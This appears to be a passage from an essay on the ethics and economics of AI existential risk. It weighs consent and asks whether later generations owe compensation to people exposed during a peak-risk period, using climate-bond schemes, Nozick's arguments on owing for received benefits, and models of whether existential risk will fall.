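In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that the paper's surgery comparison ignores the patient's preferences and leaves the decision to a planner who adds up everyone's welfare. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably has the final say in surgery, and that an analysis of the odds can inform a decision whoever makes it. On this reading, a surgeon should tell the patient his figures before asking for consent, but the figures can't replace consent.

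Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He thinks the consent of a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable minimum, but doesn't ask for everyone's agreement.

A defender of the comparison has two answers. First, doctors operate on unconscious patients in an emergency because they assume the patients would want to live, and it is similarly impossible to ask eight billion people for consent. Second, if a majority refuses the operation, an 80-year-old who wanted it will probably die without it.

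The comparison with an emergency is weak. Doctors presume consent when they can neither ask the patient nor wait, but a government could ask most adults, and Häggström expects them to say no. The point about the 80-year-old is better, because denying someone else a benefit also needs a justification. But the 80-year-old's wish to take the risk doesn't mean the 25-year-old has agreed to it.

Consent is also much of the reason a surgeon owes the patient nothing for the risk. The patient weighed the danger against the benefit and accepted both. Without that agreement, an expected benefit can reduce or eliminate the loss a developer must pay for, but the people exposed can still object that the developer made the choice for them. If a surgeon operates on a patient who refused and the patient is cured, the patient may have no loss to claim for, but the surgeon still had no right to operate.

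## Whether later generations owe those who lived through the peak

If AI brings great benefits and the danger passes, many of the people who enjoy those benefits will never have faced the danger. Suppose the peak period ends in 2040, and a woman born in 2060 grows up with cures for most diseases and hardly any risk of extinction. Does she owe anything to the people who lived through the peak? If so, how could she compensate the many who died before she was born?

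In the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh observes that future people cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance, sue, or compensate anyone for protecting them. One proposal would nevertheless make future people pay for protection from climate change. The proposal doesn't mention AI, so applying it to people exposed to AI risk is an inference.

### The World Climate Bank

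*A World Climate Bank* (Broome and Foley 2016) argues that governments could control climate change without anyone making a sacrifice. It compares generations to two islands. The wind carries smog from Windward Island to Leeward Island, and blows so hard that the Leeward Islanders can't send anything back to pay for cleaner air. But if the Windward Islanders regularly float gifts downwind, they can cut their smog and keep some of the gifts as payment. The Leeward Islanders then get fewer gifts but cleaner air, and both islands can end up better off.

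People alive now leave their successors roads and factories as well as greenhouse gases. They can therefore pay themselves for cutting emissions by leaving fewer roads and factories, in effect borrowing from their successors. The table gives a hypothetical example for a generation that produces $100,000 per person. A dollar invested in roads and factories is worth $2 to successors, and spending $3,000 on emission cuts spares them $10,000 of damage. The last column applies the same borrowing to AI risk.

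| | Do nothing | Present people pay for the cuts | Borrow for the cuts | Borrow to pay people for AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present consumption | $80,000 | $77,000 | $80,500 | $83,500 |
| Roads and factories | $20,000 | $20,000 | $16,500 | $16,500 |
| Emission cuts | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $0 |
| Successors' gain or loss | $0 | +$10,000 | +$3,000 | −$7,000 |

In the third column, a public bank sells $3,500 of bonds per person. It spends $3,000 on emission cuts and gives each person $500 to spend, which more than makes up for the burden of the cuts. Savers buy the bonds with money they would otherwise have invested in roads and factories. The borrowing pushes up interest rates, so companies drop their least profitable projects first.

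Broome and Foley point out that borrowers and lenders are always alive at the same time, although people sometimes call this borrowing from the future. When the bonds fall due, a later government taxes people alive then to pay bondholders who are also alive then, so the payments cancel out across the generation as a whole. The successors' loss is the $3,500 of roads and factories that nobody built.

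Critics have questioned whether the scheme spares everyone a sacrifice. Lawlor argues that it depends on doubtful assumptions and could harm both present and future generations. This could happen, for example, if the government borrowed the money and the emission cuts then failed, leaving later generations with fewer factories and a damaged climate. Arrhenius, in *A World Climate Bank*, a response to the proposal, objects that the result depends on how many people are born. If the population were much larger, the same resources could leave each person with a bad life.

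### Paying for a risk instead of paying for protection

When the money goes to people for bearing a risk, successors still lose roads and factories but get nothing in return, because the payment doesn't make AI any safer. In the table they are $7,000 worse off. They may be very rich thanks to AI and hardly notice the loss, but they would have had the AI without making the payment. Broome and Foley can recommend their scheme on the ground that everyone gains from it, but a scheme that pays for exposure needs a separate argument that successors owe the money.

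Borrowing to make AI safer is closer to the original proposal. Later generations would inherit fewer factories but have a better chance of being born into a surviving world, and people alive now would face less danger. In *Climate change and the threat of disaster*, Rendall (2011) makes a related case for insuring against climate catastrophe at our grandchildren's expense. He argues that any significant risk of catastrophe justifies expensive precautions because there may be a vast number of future people.

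### What lenders would charge

A lender gets the money back only if humanity survives. Suppose lenders would accept 3% interest a year in a safe world. With a 2% chance of extinction each year, lenders who care only about their average return will want about 5.1% (1.03 ÷ 0.98 − 1). On a ten-year loan of $1,000, the government would have to repay $1,645 instead of $1,344.

Fear of extinction tends to raise interest rates on every kind of saving, not just government bonds. A factory would also be worthless to its owner after extinction, so a saver gains nothing by choosing it over a bond, and the alternative is to spend the money now.

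A disaster that leaves survivors is different, because some lenders would be alive and holding worthless bonds. If there were also a 1% yearly chance that a disaster bankrupted the government without killing its lenders, they would want about 6.2% interest. They would probably ask for more, since they would lose their money when they needed it most.

The extra interest that lenders receive only makes up for the chance that the loan is never repaid, so it can't replace a payment to everyone exposed to the danger. Someone who lends $1 million for ten years at 5.1% gets about $301,000 more than at 3%, if humanity survives. A farmer with no savings faces the same chance of death as the lender but gets no extra interest.

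### Paying people before they die

A public loan would let people receive money while they are alive and leave later generations to repay it. Pensions could do the same. Broome and Foley describe three generations, A, B and C, in which A and C never meet. B pays A a larger pension when A is old, and C later does the same for B. B recovers what it paid, so C has in effect paid A.

If a government waited until 2060 to decide what successors owed, it could directly pay only the exposed people who were still alive. It could give the shares of those who had died to their heirs, as the United States does for some families of people who lived downwind of nuclear tests. But most heirs would be successors themselves, so successors would mostly be paying each other instead of compensating the people who had died.

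If the government borrows to pay compensation early, some of the people it compensates may also have to repay the loan. Someone born in 2039, the last year of the peak, would be a 31-year-old taxpayer when bonds due in 2070 were repaid, and would not turn 65 until 2104. To charge mainly people who were never exposed, the government would have to carry the debt for 60 years or more, or exempt everyone born before 2040 from the tax.

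Broome and Foley want loans lasting around 300 years, because carbon dioxide leaves the air so slowly. In bond markets, "long-term" means about 50 years, and few governments could borrow on good terms for 300. Broome and Foley therefore propose an international bank backed by carbon taxes or a share of national revenues. To discourage countries from leaving, they would make membership a condition of belonging to bodies such as the World Trade Organization. A tax on AI profits could similarly back a bank for AI risk, which could also raise money for people in countries that can borrow only at high interest rates.

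### Benefits nobody asked for

Broome and Foley deny that the present generation has a right to compensation for cutting emissions. They would still pay it because governments won't accept a sacrifice, which they call disappointing. If someone harms you every day and you pay them to stop, you may both be better off, but the harm was still an injustice. Their reason for denying a right applies to AI companies that want money to stop, but not to most people exposed to AI risk, who aren't creating the danger.

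Broome and Foley would also pay the owners of coal and oil only what their reserves are worth. They argue that current prices are too high because burning all those reserves would destroy the economy that was supposed to buy them. By the same reasoning, a halted AI company couldn't claim compensation for future profits from systems likely to kill its customers.

The exposed have done nothing to forfeit a claim, but this does not explain why their successors should be the ones to pay. One possible reason is the *beneficiary-pays* principle, which says that people who gain from something at others' expense should share the cost, even if they did nothing wrong. Nozick applies a similar principle when he says that airline passengers should cover the cost of aircraft noise. But passengers choose to buy tickets, whereas the woman born in 2060 never chose to have AI developed.

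In the fifth chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick argues that people don't owe anything just because they received a benefit. He is responding to the *principle of fairness*, proposed by the philosophers Herbert Hart and John Rawls. It says that when people accept limits on their freedom as part of a fair joint project, others who benefit from it must accept the same limits. Nozick imagines that 364 of your neighbours find a public address system and assign each adult one day a year to play records and tell stories on it. You have sometimes opened your window to listen. Nozick thinks you don't have to take your turn when it comes, since you might prefer keeping your day to having the broadcasts.

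Nozick argues that you don't have to take your turn running the neighbourhood broadcasts for a day, even if they are worth more to you than the day. Your neighbours might enjoy them far more than you do, and it isn't clear why you should then contribute as much as they do. He adds that nobody may throw books into people's houses and then demand payment for them. He also denies that everything we inherit from "long-forgotten people" creates a "general floating debt" that society can collect.

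This is a good argument against an AI company that charges later generations for its cures. It is less effective against the people exposed to the risk, because they wouldn't be charging for a gift. Suppose the man throwing books breaks your neighbour's window on the way to your house, then disappears. The window costs $20 and the book is worth $50 to you. Your neighbour asks only for help with the window, and you could pay the whole $20 and still be $30 better off. If the book were worth only $5 to you, Nozick's objection would apply again to a demand for $20, so a reasonable limit is that nobody should pay more than they gained.

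Nozick could reply that your neighbour's claim is against the man who broke the window. That seems right as long as somebody can find him and he can pay. Successors likewise imposed nothing on anyone, so AI developers and their shareholders should pay first. The case for charging successors is strongest when the developers no longer exist or can't pay in full. Even then, it may support only a moral duty, since Nozick distinguishes having an obligation from other people having the right to enforce it.

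A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the window broke, whereas people who come through the peak unhurt were only exposed to a risk. If risk isn't a harm in itself, later generations have no loss to share with them, and these people can only claim compensation for bearing the risk, as an insurer claims a premium. Later generations have a clearer duty to people who suffered losses, such as families bereaved by a smaller AI disaster on the way to safe AI.

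It is also hard to say how much a particular successor gained. AI will change where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so the woman born in 2060 probably wouldn't exist if nobody had built it. In that case, she can't be better off than she would have been without AI, because she wouldn't have been born. Broome (2024), in *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024*, accepts that ordinary ideas of efficiency fail when a policy changes which people are born or how many. He offers a replacement, but says it makes the usual lessons less important in practice.

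Later generations might instead owe money as citizens of a state that took the risk. American taxpayers born after the last open-air nuclear test now help pay the downwinders, and most people don't find that unfair. They are paying the debts of a government that still exists. If a government promoted AI and its citizens bore the danger, its later taxpayers could owe something for the same reason, whether or not they gained from AI. But that wouldn't oblige someone born in Kenya in 2060 to pay for risks that the American or Chinese government took.

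### Builders, investors, voters and children

People who knowingly helped to create the danger have weaker claims on later generations. An AI company's founder chose the risk and took much of the profit. It would be strange to tax people in 2060 to compensate that founder for being exposed to it.

Investors vary more. A venture capitalist who financed a laboratory is in much the same position as the founder, but a retired teacher may own $500 of AI shares through a pension fund without knowing it. Deducting investment profits from the payment would treat them both reasonably without anyone having to judge their motives. Voters are harder to deal with, because ballots are secret and someone who votes for a candidate who favours AI may be voting mainly about taxes. People in countries with no advanced AI companies usually had no vote on the matter, so they have a better claim than most Americans.

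Children have the strongest claim against developers, since they had no say and have the most years to lose. It is less clear that they have the strongest claim against later generations, because they are the people most likely to survive into the safer period and enjoy its benefits. A child who is five in 2035 would be 30 in 2060, with the same cures available as someone born that year. An 85-year-old who dies in 2038 would have faced the danger for years and received none of the cures. Later generations therefore have more reason to compensate the old person, even though that person had fewer years at stake.

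A government could pay each exposed person the same amount, plus a supplement for people who are very old or ill. It would have to pay during the peak, before it knew who would live long enough to benefit.

### Whether the danger will pass

All of this assumes that the danger falls. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought civilisations might go through a *time of perils*, in which they have the power to destroy themselves but haven't yet learned to control it. The philosopher David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* examines this idea for existential risk of every kind. If the risk of catastrophe stays at 20% a century, humanity will survive four more centuries on average. If it falls to 0.1% after two centuries, the average is about 640 centuries. The people who lived through those first two centuries would have faced far more danger than nearly everyone after them.

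Thorstad doubts the main reasons for expecting such a fall in risk. One is that humanity will grow wiser, but he finds few details about how this would reduce the risk by so much. He calculates that even if a country with 5% of the world's people came to care about everyone on Earth, its reasons for reducing the risk would become at most twenty times as strong. Another is that people will settle other planets. That would protect them from asteroids, but Thorstad sees little reason to think that a hostile superintelligence that could take over the Earth couldn't also reach Mars.

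Thorstad takes more seriously an economic argument that risk might rise with economic growth and then fall, because richer people can afford more safety and have more to lose. He objects that in the model behind this argument the danger comes from consumption, while the people most worried about extinction think it comes from new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could deflect one towards it.

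Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, changed the model and believe it now withstands his criticism. In their version, better technology directly raises the yearly risk, but a society can reduce that risk by giving up some consumption. If *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of possible consumption that people keep, then

consumption = *A* × *x*, and yearly risk = *k* × *A*ᵅ × *x*ᵝ,

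where *k* is a constant and β is larger than both α and 1. Suppose α is 1, β is 2, and technology becomes ten times as advanced. A society that gives up nothing becomes ten times as rich and faces ten times the risk. If it gives up 80% of its possible consumption, it is still twice as rich as before, and its yearly risk falls by 60% (10 × 0.2² = 0.4). Rich people have good reason to accept that trade, because another dollar matters less to them than a longer future does.

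This shows how the danger could fall even if technology keeps getting more dangerous, but not that governments would choose the safer policy. Thorstad points out that each country gets only a fraction of the benefit from making the world safer, so each would rather leave the expense to others. Growiec and Prettner add that if a powerful AI's values became fixed before anyone realised that growth was raising the risk, the AI might underestimate the danger and do nothing about it.

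AI risk might also fall if the main danger comes from building the first superintelligent system, because people who survive that step won't have to face it again. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish this kind of risk, which comes from moving to a new technology, from the risk of being in a dangerous state, such as a world full of nuclear weapons. Thorstad deliberately leaves aside the argument that AI itself could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of something able to manage the risks. So his doubts are good reasons not to assume that overall danger will fall, but they don't show whether AI risk will.

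The claim against later generations depends on whether the risk falls after the peak. In the earlier example, people in the peak decade face a total risk of 18.3%, far more than people in a later decade. If the risk never drops, the woman born in 2060 also faces 18.3% in each decade of her life. She would have as much right to ask her own successors for payment as earlier people had to ask her. If technology keeps making the world more dangerous, the people who left her that technology may owe her something instead.

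A government borrowing in 2030 couldn't know which of these would happen. It could sell bonds that pay out more if experts later agree that the risk has fallen, but savers would want a higher return for the uncertainty, and the experts might never agree. It could also fund the repayments with a tax on AI profits, so that successors pay less if the benefits never arrive. Waiting to see whether the danger passes would make it clearer what successors owe, but more of the people exposed would die before anyone paid them.
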